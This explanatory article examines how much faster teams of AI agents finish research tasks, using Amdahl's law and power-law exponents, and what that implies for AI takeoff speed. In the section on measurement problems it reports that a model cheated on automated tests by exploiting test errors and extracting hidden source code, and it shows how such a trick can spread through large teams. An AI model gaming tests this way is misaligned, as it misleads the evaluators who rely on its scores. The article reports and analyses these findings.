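# Parallelisability of research tasks and its effect on AI takeoff speed

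## What does it mean for research to be parallelisable?

Research is parallelisable to the extent that several workers can finish it sooner by working at the same time. Marking a stack of survey forms is almost fully parallelisable, since ten clerks take about a tenth as long as one. A medical trial that follows its patients for five years takes five years whether ten doctors run it or a thousand. Most research falls somewhere between, and exactly where now matters for forecasts of AI, because AI companies have begun to hand parts of AI research to AI systems they can run in very large numbers.

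These systems are agents, which are language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that work towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line. An agent team is a group of agents that work on one task at the same time and share information. Journalists often call a large team a swarm. In September 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, the AI company OpenAI announced that a team of 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem in mathematics. The futurist Ramez Naam writes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the agents ran for 88 hours.

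The link to forecasting goes back to a 1965 argument by I. J. Good, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) takes as its starting point. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design better machines than humans can, and its successors could do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any period in which AI progress accelerates because AI is improving AI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.

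A feedback loop in which AI improves AI could work solely by making each new AI think better than the last. According to the economist Phil Trammell in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), most models of this loop rely instead on increasing the number of AI researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. How far this process can go depends on how much more a large group of researchers achieves than a small one.

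### A project as steps that wait for one another

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of six changes to a training method improves a language model most. The project might look like this, with the working days each step takes one person:

| Step | Days | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the study | 1 | nothing |
| Write the training code | 4 | the plan |
| Clean the data | 3 | the plan |
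| Run and analyse six small experiments | 3 each | the code and the data |
| Compare the results and pick a winner | 1 | all six experiments |
| Confirm the winner on a larger model | 3 | the comparison |

The project takes one person 30 days. Two people need 18, because one can write code while the other cleans data, and then each can run three experiments. Three people need 15. Adding a fourth or fifth person doesn't help, because the six experiments still take two rounds. Six people need 12 days, and adding more doesn't shorten the project further, because planning, writing the code, running an experiment, comparing and confirming must happen in sequence and together take 12 days.

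A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that workers must do one after another. However many workers the project has, it cannot finish in less time than those steps take.

The path depends partly on the team's choices. A team in a hurry with plenty of chips could skip the small experiments and try all six changes on the larger model at once. If each large run still took three days, the project would take nine days instead of 12, but it would need six expensive runs instead of one. Running more experiments at once doesn't reduce the time inside each run, which Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run.

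The example also favours large groups by assuming that nobody repeats anyone else's work or spends time explaining their own. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing, where a firm that doubles all its inputs can at least make the same goods twice, and two cars are worth more than one. If two research teams find the same algorithm, the result is still only one algorithm. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can find different useful things to do and combine the results, both of which take effort.

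### Two formulas for speed-up

Speed-up is the time one worker needs to reach a given result divided by the time a group needs to reach it. Six people on the project above have a speed-up of 30/12, or 2.5. Two common formulas describe how speed-up changes with the number of workers, N, and they give very different results when N is large.

The older one comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against machines that link many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which seemed inherently sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Even if everything else ran in parallel, he expected such machines to run at most five to seven times as fast as sequential ones.

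Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The law that carries his name appears as a formula in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, and in slightly rearranged form it reads:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of a lone worker's time that goes into serial work, which only one worker can do at a time. If the lone worker takes time 1 to do the whole job, N workers take s for the serial part and (1 − s)/N for the rest, which they split evenly. If a tenth of the work is serial and there are 100 workers, the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, a speed-up of about 9.2. As N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s, which is 10 in this example.

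Amdahl's law can still overstate the possible speedup. In the example project, five of the 30 days (planning, comparing, confirming) allow only one person at a time, so s is one sixth and the formula gives a cap of 6. The true cap is 2.5, because the formula assumes that any number of people can share the other 25 days evenly, but nobody can divide a three-day experiment among a hundred people. The formula also ignores the slowdown from coordination. Amdahl knew about this problem, and estimated that two processors sharing one memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they would interfere with each other.

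Economists prefer a power law:

speed-up = N^λ

When the parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), is 1, workers divide the job perfectly, and when it is 0, extra workers bring no gain. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher quoted by Understanding AI, expects real tasks usually to fall between those values. Economists call the shortfall below 1 the stepping-on-toes effect, meaning that adding researchers who work at the same time brings diminishing returns because of duplication and coordination costs. The power law combines waiting, duplication and meetings into one number instead of modelling a task's individual steps, which makes it convenient but a little opaque.

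For 100 workers the power law gives a speed-up of 6.3 at λ = 0.4, 10 at λ = 0.5 and 25 at λ = 0.7. Larger groups pull the two formulas apart:

| Workers | Amdahl's law, s = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 16 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 40 | 100 | 631 |

Amdahl's law caps the speedup from adding workers, while the power law lets it grow indefinitely. At ten workers, a task with a tenth of its work serial speeds up about as much as a power-law task with λ = 0.7, so someone who tested only one worker and ten could not tell which law applied. At 10,000 workers the two predictions differ by a factor of 63. Any single task with a critical path has a maximum speedup, so a power law can at best describe it over a limited range of group sizes. Trammell also doubts that the power law holds without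 limit for research as a whole, because the tools available at any given time can absorb only so many researchers.

### Reading λ from measurements, and what speed costs

Anyone with two finishing times can work out λ by turning the power law round:

λ = ln(speed-up) / ln(N)

If one agent needs 48 hours for a task and a team of ten needs 12, the speed-up is 4 and λ is ln 4 / ln 10, about 0.60. If nobody has timed a single agent, λ can be calculated from two teams of different sizes, as the logarithm of the ratio of their times divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes.

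The value of λ depends on the size of the group. The same example project yields a λ of 0.74 with two workers, 0.51 with six and 0.37 with twelve. Between six workers and twelve the exponent is zero, because the second six contribute nothing. A λ measured on a small team will therefore tend to overestimate the speed-up from a large one, at least for a single task of fixed size. The speed-up is also undefined if a lone agent never finishes the task, and an experimenter who drops such tasks from the average may be dropping the ones where a team matters most.

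Speed has a price in labour. N workers who finish N^λ times as fast as one worker put in N/N^λ times the hours, so

total labour = N^(1−λ) × the labour of one worker

If a task would take one person 1,000 hours, then at λ = 0.5 a hundred people would finish it in 100 hours, but they would work 10,000 hours in total, ten times as many as the lone worker. At λ = 0.7 the multiple is about 4, and at λ = 0.4 about 16. The extra hours add to the wage bill when the workers are human, and when they are AI agents the extra hours take up computing power that a laboratory could have used for something else.

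The power law also gives the number of workers needed for a chosen speed-up. Naam calculates that, for power-law returns in general, doubling the output takes four times the input with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times with 0.2 and 1,024 times with 0.1. Whether a project can double its pace without ruinous expense therefore depends on whether the exponent is 0.5 or 0.2.

### Speed, quality and throughput

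The claim that a thousand agents "do more" than one can mean several things, and λ as defined so far measures only how much sooner a group finishes one given task. A manager with sixty people can't answer the example project's original question in fewer than 12 days, but she can use the extra people in other ways.

She might keep the 12 days and have her staff test sixty changes to the training method instead of the six in the first plan. This would give her a higher-quality result in the same time, though it is hard to say in advance how much better. The best of sixty changes is probably better than the best of six, but it is unlikely to be ten times as good. To convert a gain in the model's test score into a speed-up, we would also need to know how long a smaller group would have taken to reach that score.

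Gustafson's dispute with Amdahl's law similarly came from asking a different question. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of the work was 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. They reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016. Amdahl's law is correct for a task of fixed size, but users with a bigger machine generally run a bigger problem, such as a simulation on a finer grid. The parallel part of the work then grows with the machine, while the serial part hardly grows. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long one processor would have needed for the enlarged job.

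Gustafson's point applies only partly to research. A laboratory with more agents will surely take on bigger studies, and its efficiency may look excellent by his measure. But this helps little when the next step can't begin until one particular question is answered.

The manager's other option is to give her sixty people unrelated projects. This raises throughput, the number of tasks finished per month, which is the easiest thing to scale because nobody waits for anybody else. Sixty people with one project each finish sixty projects in 30 days, or two a day. If she sorts them into ten teams of six, each team finishes its project in 12 days, which is 2.5 times sooner, but the organisation completes only 0.83 projects a day. Output falls by a factor of 2.4 because a team of six uses 72 person-days on a project that one person could finish in 30. A company that reports an enormous volume of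 work by its agents may therefore be describing throughput, which is weak evidence of how fast those agents could finish one hard project together.

Much of the argument over AI takeoff depends on this distinction. Naam's scepticism about agent teams, for instance, rests on the claim that more agents help far more with speed than with solving harder problems.

### From one task to a whole field

Growth economists use λ for yet another quantity, the rate of progress of an entire field or economy. The standard equation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is

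dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, δ is the productivity of each, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With N times as many researchers, the field moves N^λ times as fast from any given level of technology. If the larger number stays constant, the field also reaches any later level in 1/N^λ of the time. This is the same power law as for a single task, but a λ measured on one task may not be the right value for this equation.

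However, the losses have different causes. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Jones and Williams, 1999) describes duplication across a whole economy. Two researchers may independently discover the same improvement to inkjet printing, or several companies may race for a patent that only one can win. In neither case is anyone waiting for a colleague to finish a step. The input also differs, since Jones and Williams measure the resources an economy devotes to research and development, while the input in a team experiment is the number of workers.

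The value of λ for a whole field can differ greatly from its value for a single task or laboratory. Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems, all worth solving, each of which takes one person a year and can't be split. λ is 0 for every task, but if the field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, it solves ten times as many problems a year, so λ for the field is 1 until the problems run out. Suppose instead that ten rival laboratories each divide their own work perfectly but all pursue the same discovery. λ is then 1 within each laboratory, but nine tenths of the field's labour is wasted.

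A forecaster who applies a number measured on a team of agents to AI research as a whole can err in either direction. A team experiment can understate what a field gains from more researchers, because a field can spread out over many problems. It can also overstate the gain, because a well-chosen test task may have no rivals, no dead ends and a clear endpoint. A long experiment also mixes two effects that the equation keeps separate, and Trammell warns that an experimenter must distinguish the growing difficulty of finding improvements from the loss that comes from working in parallel. Measurements on single tasks are still useful because they are almost the only direct evidence on how agents work together, but applying them to a field requires a further assumption.

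That assumption matters much more once a laboratory can copy its researchers. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that automated AI research could soon lead to billions of AI agents, a workforce that no human institution has had to organise. If the power law still held at that scale, a million times as many researchers would speed up a field about 1,000-fold at λ = 0.5 but only about 16-fold at λ = 0.2.

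## How much sooner do teams of agents finish cybersecurity and terminal tasks?

Cybersecurity and terminal tasks are easier to time than most work. In a typical cybersecurity task, an agent tries to break into a practice system that testers have set up. In a terminal task, it types commands to get something done, such as repairing a program that won't start. These tasks can take an agent hours, and a short script can usually check whether it succeeded. An experimenter can therefore give the same task to one agent and to a team of ten and compare their finishing times without a human judge.

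The most direct estimate of λ for AI agents comes from Toby Ord. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he puts it between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and thinks economists' estimates for human teams are similar. The newsletter doesn't break this range down by kind of task. λ should vary from task to task, since it depends on how much of a task has to wait for other parts, so the range is best read as a rough average.

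OpenAI offers the model with a mode called Ultra that creates such teams. According to *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Ships Subagent Decomposition* (Park, 2026), a thinly sourced news article, the model breaks a command-line task into parts and starts a subagent on each. The subagents coordinate while they work instead of only merging their results at the end. Each subagent uses its own tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, so the task costs considerably more. Park doesn't say how much more, but λ gives a rough estimate.

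### What a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 means in hours and tokens

Take a task that one agent finishes in eight hours. If the power law holds, teams at the two ends of Ord's range would need these times, and would put in this much work altogether:

| Agents | Time at λ = 0.5 | Time at λ = 0.7 | Agent-hours at λ = 0.5 | Agent-hours at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 h | 8 h | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 h | 3 h | 16 | 12 |
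| 16 | 2 h | 1 h 9 min | 32 | 18 |
| 64 | 1 h | 26 min | 64 | 28 |

Each doubling of the team makes it 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast and multiplies total agent-hours by 1.4 to 1.2. If tokens rise in line with agent-hours, a team of 16 at λ = 0.5 uses four times as many tokens as a single agent and finishes in a quarter of the time. In practice, tokens follow agent-hours only loosely, because an agent uses few tokens while waiting for a colleague's result and many when reading a hundred messages from colleagues.

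Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the deadline. A hospital defending its network during an attack would pay four times as much to finish in two hours instead of eight. But if there are 16 unrelated programs to repair, giving each agent its own program would finish the whole set sooner than having the team work on them one at a time.

The difference between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7 matters little for four agents but a great deal for 10,000. OpenAI's 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. If Ord's range applied at that scale, a single agent would have needed about a year at λ = 0.5 and more than six years at λ = 0.7.

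### Teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives results for several team sizes. According to Understanding AI, the card shows the biggest improvement between one agent and ten, and much smaller gains beyond that. On one chart, 100 agents were far ahead of teams of ten and 30 after two hours of work, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

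To get λ from scores like these, an analyst has to find out how long each team took to reach the same score.

λ is easier to calculate if the score rises logarithmically with thinking time, so that each tenfold increase in time adds the same number of points. Naam notes that many curves look roughly like this over the range that researchers have measured. Suppose a tenfold increase in time adds ten points, and a tenfold increase in agents, with the time held fixed, adds six. Then λ is 6/10, or 0.6, because multiplying the number of agents by ten raises the score as much as multiplying the time by 10^0.6.

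If one λ held for all of Anthropic's team sizes, a team's score would depend only on its size raised to the power λ, multiplied by the hours it had worked. Each smaller team would then match the two-hour score of the 100 agents at a predictable time:

| Agents | Hours needed at λ = 0.5 | Hours needed at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |

The power law predicts that smaller teams eventually match what a larger team has done, and we can calculate λ from how much longer they take. If ten agents needed four hours to match what 100 had done in two, λ between those team sizes would be 0.30. If they needed eight hours, it would be 0.60.

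We can use the team of 30 to check whether a single λ describes all the curves. If 30 agents caught up after four hours, λ between 30 and 100 agents would be 0.58. With the same λ, ten agents should catch up after about seven and a half hours. If they took ten hours instead, λ between ten and 30 agents would be 0.83, and a single value would no longer describe the curves.

The small gains beyond ten agents are harder to reconcile with a single λ. Going from one agent to ten should multiply the effective working time by the same amount as going from ten to 100. On a logarithmic curve, both steps should add the same number of points, but in Anthropic's results the second step added much less.

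One explanation is that coordination losses grow with team size, which lowers λ. Another is that the scores approach a ceiling. Once a team has solved everything the model can solve, extra agents and extra hours stop helping, and teams of every size end up with similar scores. The two-hour result suggests that a ceiling is at least part of the explanation. If λ had dropped to zero beyond ten agents, 100 agents could not have been far ahead of ten at any point.

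Final scores are a poor guide to speed when there is a ceiling. The 100 agents ended with about the same score as ten, but they reached it sooner. The early part of the curves is more informative, but a lead at two hours is also compatible with a λ well below Ord's range, because even with λ at 0.3, 100 agents would work twice as fast as ten.

Ten agents may also outperform one for reasons other than speed. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and Understanding AI suggests that a team could get around this limit because each member handles only part of the material. A lone agent that loses track of a long task might never reach the team's score, however long it runs, and the speed-up is then undefined. This happened with one task in a test by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, because only the team completed it.

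### Racing several attempts instead of splitting the task

Extra agents can save time even if they don't divide the work. A laboratory can have each agent attempt the whole task and stop when the first one finishes. This helps whenever some attempts are faster than others by chance.

Suppose an attempt is equally likely to take two, six or ten hours, for an average of six. If three agents each make an attempt at the same time, the fastest takes 3.3 hours on average. That is a speed-up of 1.8 and a λ of 0.54, even though the agents don't work together. Running a hundred attempts brings the time down to two hours, the shortest an attempt can take, so the speed-up can never exceed 3.

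*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of running agents in parallel. It uses GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of searching the web, reading files or writing code. One question is how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa published between 2000 and 2009. An existing Microsoft system called Magentic-One answered it in three minutes and six steps. On a harder question, the system took 13 minutes and 20 steps and still failed.

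Magentic-One is a small team of agents, with an orchestrator that makes a plan and calls on four helpers, one each for web pages, files, programming and running commands. The helpers take turns, so the whole team counts as one worker for timing. Zhang and colleagues' method, M1-Parallel, runs three of these teams at once, each with its own plan, and stops all of them when the first returns an answer.

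One question involves the birthplaces of American presidents. One plan was to scroll through a long Wikipedia page and rely on the model's own knowledge for each town's coordinates. Another was to jump straight to the relevant section of the same page and look up the coordinates by web search. The third, which finished first, was to take the list from a different website and write a short program to fetch the coordinates.

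The main experiment covered 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, with five runs of each, and all the agents that needed a language model used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues also tried five teams. The table gives the speed-up and cost they report relative to one team, the λ that follows from each speed-up, and the cost that would follow if money rose exactly in line with hours worked:

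| Teams racing | Speed-up | λ | Reported cost | Teams divided by speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 0.43 to 0.54 | 1.7 to 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.37 to 0.49 | 2.2 to 2.6 times | 2.3 to 2.8 |

For example, three teams with a speed-up of 1.8 have a λ of ln 1.8 / ln 3, or 0.54, and together they work 3/1.8, or about 1.7, times as many hours as one team. The reported costs are close to this prediction. Stopping early reduces the cost, since three teams that all ran to the end would cost about three times as much as one. A user who pays 70 to 80 per cent more gets the answer in roughly 60 per cent of the time.

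Going from three teams to five brought little extra speed, and λ fell. If the power law had held with the exponents from three teams, five teams would have been 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast as one, but the reported speedups were 1.8 to 2.2 times.

Amdahl's law comes closer. If every attempt needs some minimum time and then has the same chance of succeeding in each further minute, racing leaves the minimum unchanged but divides the average extra wait by the number of attempts. This gives Amdahl's formula, with the minimum time in place of the serial work. The results for three teams imply that the minimum makes up a third to 44 per cent of the average time, so the formula predicts a speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 for five teams.

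Data from only two team sizes, with some error in each, can't show which formula is right. If the power law continued to hold, 100 racing teams would be 7 to 12 times as fast as one, whereas under Amdahl's law the speed-up would stay below 3. The Amdahl forecast seems more plausible for GAIA, because a question that takes several web searches has some minimum solution time, even for the luckiest team.

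The study is also hard to compare with tests on terminal tasks because M1-Parallel accepts the first answer, even if it is wrong. In the birthplace example, one plan ended early with an incorrect answer after the agents noticed that the search was becoming long and repetitive. An early mistake like this can become the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of questions answered correctly held steady, so the speed-up wasn't simply a result of hasty errors, but they measured the time to any answer, whether or not it was correct. In most terminal tasks, software can check each attempt, so the agents can continue until one succeeds.

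Another method was to let several teams finish and have the language model judge between their answers. With three teams, this method solved three more questions out of 53 at the easiest level, five more out of 86 at the middle level and one more out of 26 at the hardest. It cost 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as one team and was generally slower, because the judge had to wait for the slowest team. Instructing the teams to choose different plans gave no clear advantage over letting the plans vary by chance, probably because some plans contained unnecessary steps added only to make them different.

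A λ of about 0.5 isn't evidence of teamwork, because the exponents for three racing teams overlap with the bottom of Ord's range even though the racers divided no work. The models, tasks and team sizes differ, so the overlap is no reason to think that GPT-5.6 Sol teams do no better than a race. To find out what teamwork adds, an experimenter would have to run the same number of agents on the same tasks without letting them communicate.

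Cybersecurity tasks particularly need such a comparison because some of them may depend on one lucky guess about where a system's weak point is. If the chance of guessing right in the next hour is the same however long an agent has been looking, ten independent agents will find the weak point in a tenth of the time, on average, that one agent would take. Racing then has a λ of 1, and a team that spent time coordinating could only be slower.

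### Problems with the measurements

Small teams give unreliable estimates of the exponent λ. Suppose four agents appear to be 2.3 times as fast as one, which implies a λ of 0.60. If the true speed-up could be a fifth lower or higher, λ could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.73, a wider range than Ord's. With 100 agents, the same error changes λ by only about 0.05. Large teams would therefore give much more precise estimates, but they cost far more to run.

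The largest known teams of agents provide little evidence about speed-ups, because measuring a speed-up requires two completion times to compare, and each of these efforts supplies at most one. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, doesn't know whether the Navier–Stokes run needed 10,000 agents. He thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hasn't tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Ord's range implies that 1,000 agents would have taken 12 to 18 days instead of fewer than four, which a second run with 1,000 agents would test directly.

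The same gap appears in cybersecurity. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into groups that divided up the work. We can't estimate λ from this attack because we don't have a completion time for a smaller team making the same attack.

A large software project is just as hard to interpret. According to BestHub's *Claude Opus 4.6 Unveils 'Swarm' Agent Teams*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They produced about 100,000 lines over some 2,000 sessions for about $20,000, and the result could compile the core of the Linux operating system. These figures show the size of the job, but measuring the speed-up would require knowing how long one agent, or four, would have taken to write an equally good compiler.

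It can also be unclear how many agents to count. BestHub reports that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can direct up to 100 subagents at once and sets the number during the task. In large searches, using subagents cut the number of steps on the critical path to between a third and a little over a fifth of what it had been. If all 100 subagents were busy throughout, λ would be 0.24 to 0.33. If only ten were busy on average, it would be 0.48 to 0.65. The number of steps also doesn't exactly measure time, since one step can take a second and another an hour.

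The figures for Opus 5.5 come from its developer, which has a commercial interest in showing that large teams are worth paying for. The published results don't make teams of 100 look good, so they are somewhat easier to believe. Independent researchers would still need to repeat the tests with the same time limits, and with racing agents for comparison.

Automatic scoring creates a different problem, because models can cheat. Park reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra than by any other public model. The model exploited errors in the tests and extracted hidden source code. Larger teams have more opportunities to do this. If each agent independently has a 2 per cent chance of finding a loophole, the chance that at least one agent in a team of 100 finds it is 87 per cent. Once the others copy the trick, the scoring software records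 a quick success, and the measured λ rises even though the trick would be worthless in real work.

Even a real speed-up on a test may not carry over to a company's own projects, where people must decide what to attempt and whether the result is good. Anthropic says its internal measures don't show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. That statement covers all the company's uses of AI, and teams of agents may be only a small part of them. Still, ten agents at the bottom of Ord's range would more than triple the speed of a single task, so gains on tasks evidently don't produce equal gains for the company.

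Finally, λ depends on how the developer trained the model as well as on the task. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and rewards them for reaching goals together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes an older approach, still common, in which developers assign each agent a fixed role in advance. A λ measured on GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be a poor guide to Opus 5.5, and a worse one to future models.

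According to Understanding AI, λ could well rise as companies get better at this training. Agents that repeat less of each other's work and send fewer useless messages would waste less time, though a task's critical path would still limit how fast they could finish.

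## Do more agents reach better results, or only the same results sooner?

Naam leans towards the view that more agents only reach the same results sooner. On this view, one agent could achieve whatever ten agents achieve in an hour by working longer, and λ gives how much longer. The rival view is that a group can reach results a single agent never would, however long it worked. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, supports the rival view with a game that teams of agents usually finished and single agents never did.

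A laboratory that runs a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher gets mediocre results very soon if groups only reach the same results sooner than individuals. If groups can also do better work, the copies might together make discoveries that none of them could make alone.

On either view, a team should be ahead of one agent after the same number of hours, so that comparison can't show which view is right. A better test is to give the lone agent much more time, or to compare the team with equally many agents that don't communicate.

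### Why extra attempts soon stop helping

The simplest way to use many agents is independent sampling, or best-of-N. N agents attempt the same task without communicating, and only the best result counts. This needs a reliable way to tell which result is best. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe the returns with a formula that holds roughly when scores follow a bell curve:

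expected best score ≈ mean + spread × √(2 ln N)

The mean is the average score of one attempt, and the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much attempts differ. Suppose one agent scores 50 points on average with a spread of 10. For 100 agents, ln 100 is about 4.6, the square root of twice that is about 3.0, and the expected best score is about 80. The formula runs a little high, so the table also gives the exact values for a bell curve:

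| Agents | Expected best, by the formula | Expected best, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 71 | 65 |
| 100 | 80 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 89 |

The first nine extra agents add 15 points, and the last 9,000 add about six. Very high scores are so rare on a bell curve that each further point takes many more attempts. One attempt in 100 scores more than 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while one in 10,000 scores more than only 3.7 above it.

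Raising the mean by ten points adds ten points at every group size. In this example, that is more than a laboratory would gain by going from 100 agents to 1,000.

Some tasks are scored only as success or failure. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent agents succeeds. But independent sampling can only find successful attempts that the model was already capable of making, so if each attempt has no chance, even a million agents will fail.

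### A hundred agents, divided three ways

Wang and colleagues tested whether communication raises the mean enough to be worthwhile. They gave 12 tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks included writing fast code for AI chips, locating the source of groundwater pollution, designing a stiff beam and breaking into a web browser. Agents had 12 hours, or six for the browser, and on most tasks they could get their attempts scored as they worked.

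With a budget of 100 agents, a user can run 100 agents separately, ten teams of ten or one team of 100, and keep the best result in each case. Each team shared a forum where members could post and read notes. Using it was optional, and the teams had no roles or manager.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27 per cent higher on average. These are six of the tasks, each with its own scale:

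| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of ten, on average | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson (mathematical proofs) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Browser Exploit | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Graph Node Classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| KDA Chunk Forward (chip code) | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Borden (groundwater) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
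| Kimi-Linear Decode (chip code) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In the Carleson task, agents had to fill gaps in a long proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which software checks every step. The score is the percentage of gaps they filled. The browser score is the number of steps reached in a sequence of 16, so the teams' lead on that task is one step.

Graph Node Classification, in which agents train a model to sort the points of a network into types, illustrates the formula. Single agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. With the exact multipliers for a bell curve, the best of 100 agents should score 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51, or 81.7, and the best of ten teams 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54, or 92.1. Both are close to the measured scores. Ten teams benefit less from luck than 100 agents because they make fewer attempts, but their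 higher mean more than makes up for this. The formula was less accurate on tasks where scores were far from a bell curve, though it still predicted the right winner on nine of the 12.

The teams lost on two tasks, Active Learning (by a small margin) and Kimi-Linear Decode. Almost every attempt at Kimi-Linear Decode failed outright, so agents had little to share.

The figures for the best of ten teams are unreliable because Wang and colleagues ran only ten or 11 teams per task. The 54.8 on Carleson mostly reflects one outstanding team. The average is more reliable. Teams of ten scored 23.2 on average, more than the best of 100 agents working alone. But team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as lone agents, so equal hours didn't always mean equal compute.

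Wang and colleagues found that one team of 100 did 8 to 30 per cent worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they compared the two. The team of 100 also scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks, and on two it did worse than the best of 100 lone agents. A single large team gets only one draw from the distribution of scores, so it can't benefit from taking the best of several. Its members may also copy each other too readily. In one team of nine on the groundwater task, six of the eight other members resubmitted a colleague's new solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good idea quickly in a small team, but in a large one it can leave almost nobody trying anything else.

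There is much less evidence about large teams than about small ones. A team of 100 on KDA Chunk Forward used 140 expensive chips for 12 hours, so Wang and colleagues ran at most two teams of that size per task. They also shortened the forum's index for the largest teams to the newest 100 titles and any unread posts. The fall beyond 64 agents might be partly due to the forum being hard to use.

The study also included teams in which one agent managed nine workers, handing out the work and collecting reports, and the workers couldn't read each other's findings. On three tasks, these teams did worse at every budget than both ordinary teams and agents working alone. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it. However, the test both added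 a manager and cut the workers off from each other, and the second change may have done more harm than the first.

### What a lone agent does with more time

The Carleson result is consistent with the view that teams only reach the same results sooner. Different agents can fill different gaps in a proof, so a team may have filled more of them after 12 hours only because it works faster, and a lone agent might have caught up in a week.

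On Graph Node Classification, a lone agent probably wouldn't have matched the average team of ten even with much more time. Lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. If each further doubling of the time added the same 0.7 points, a lone agent would need about 38 doublings, or hundreds of millions of years, to match the team. An agent with a much later deadline might plan differently, so the extrapolation isn't a forecast, but these agents had clearly almost stopped improving.

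A team of ten agents scored 27 points higher than one agent. About 17 of those points could come from luck alone, since the best of ten lone agents averaged 69.1. Communication accounts for the other 10 points. It added nothing for teams of two, which scored 57.4 after six hours, compared with 57.6 for the better of two lone agents.

Park and colleagues ran a similar test on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that rarely finishes any of these games. Teams of three or five agents shared a log and a set of files. Each agent had to claim a different approach at the start, and could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing that it produced clearly better results.

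Teams of five finished 8.0 per cent of games, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five agents working alone. It would have taken 33 lone agents to match the teams. In the game LP85, none of 64 lone agents finished, but teams of five finished in 65 per cent of attempts.

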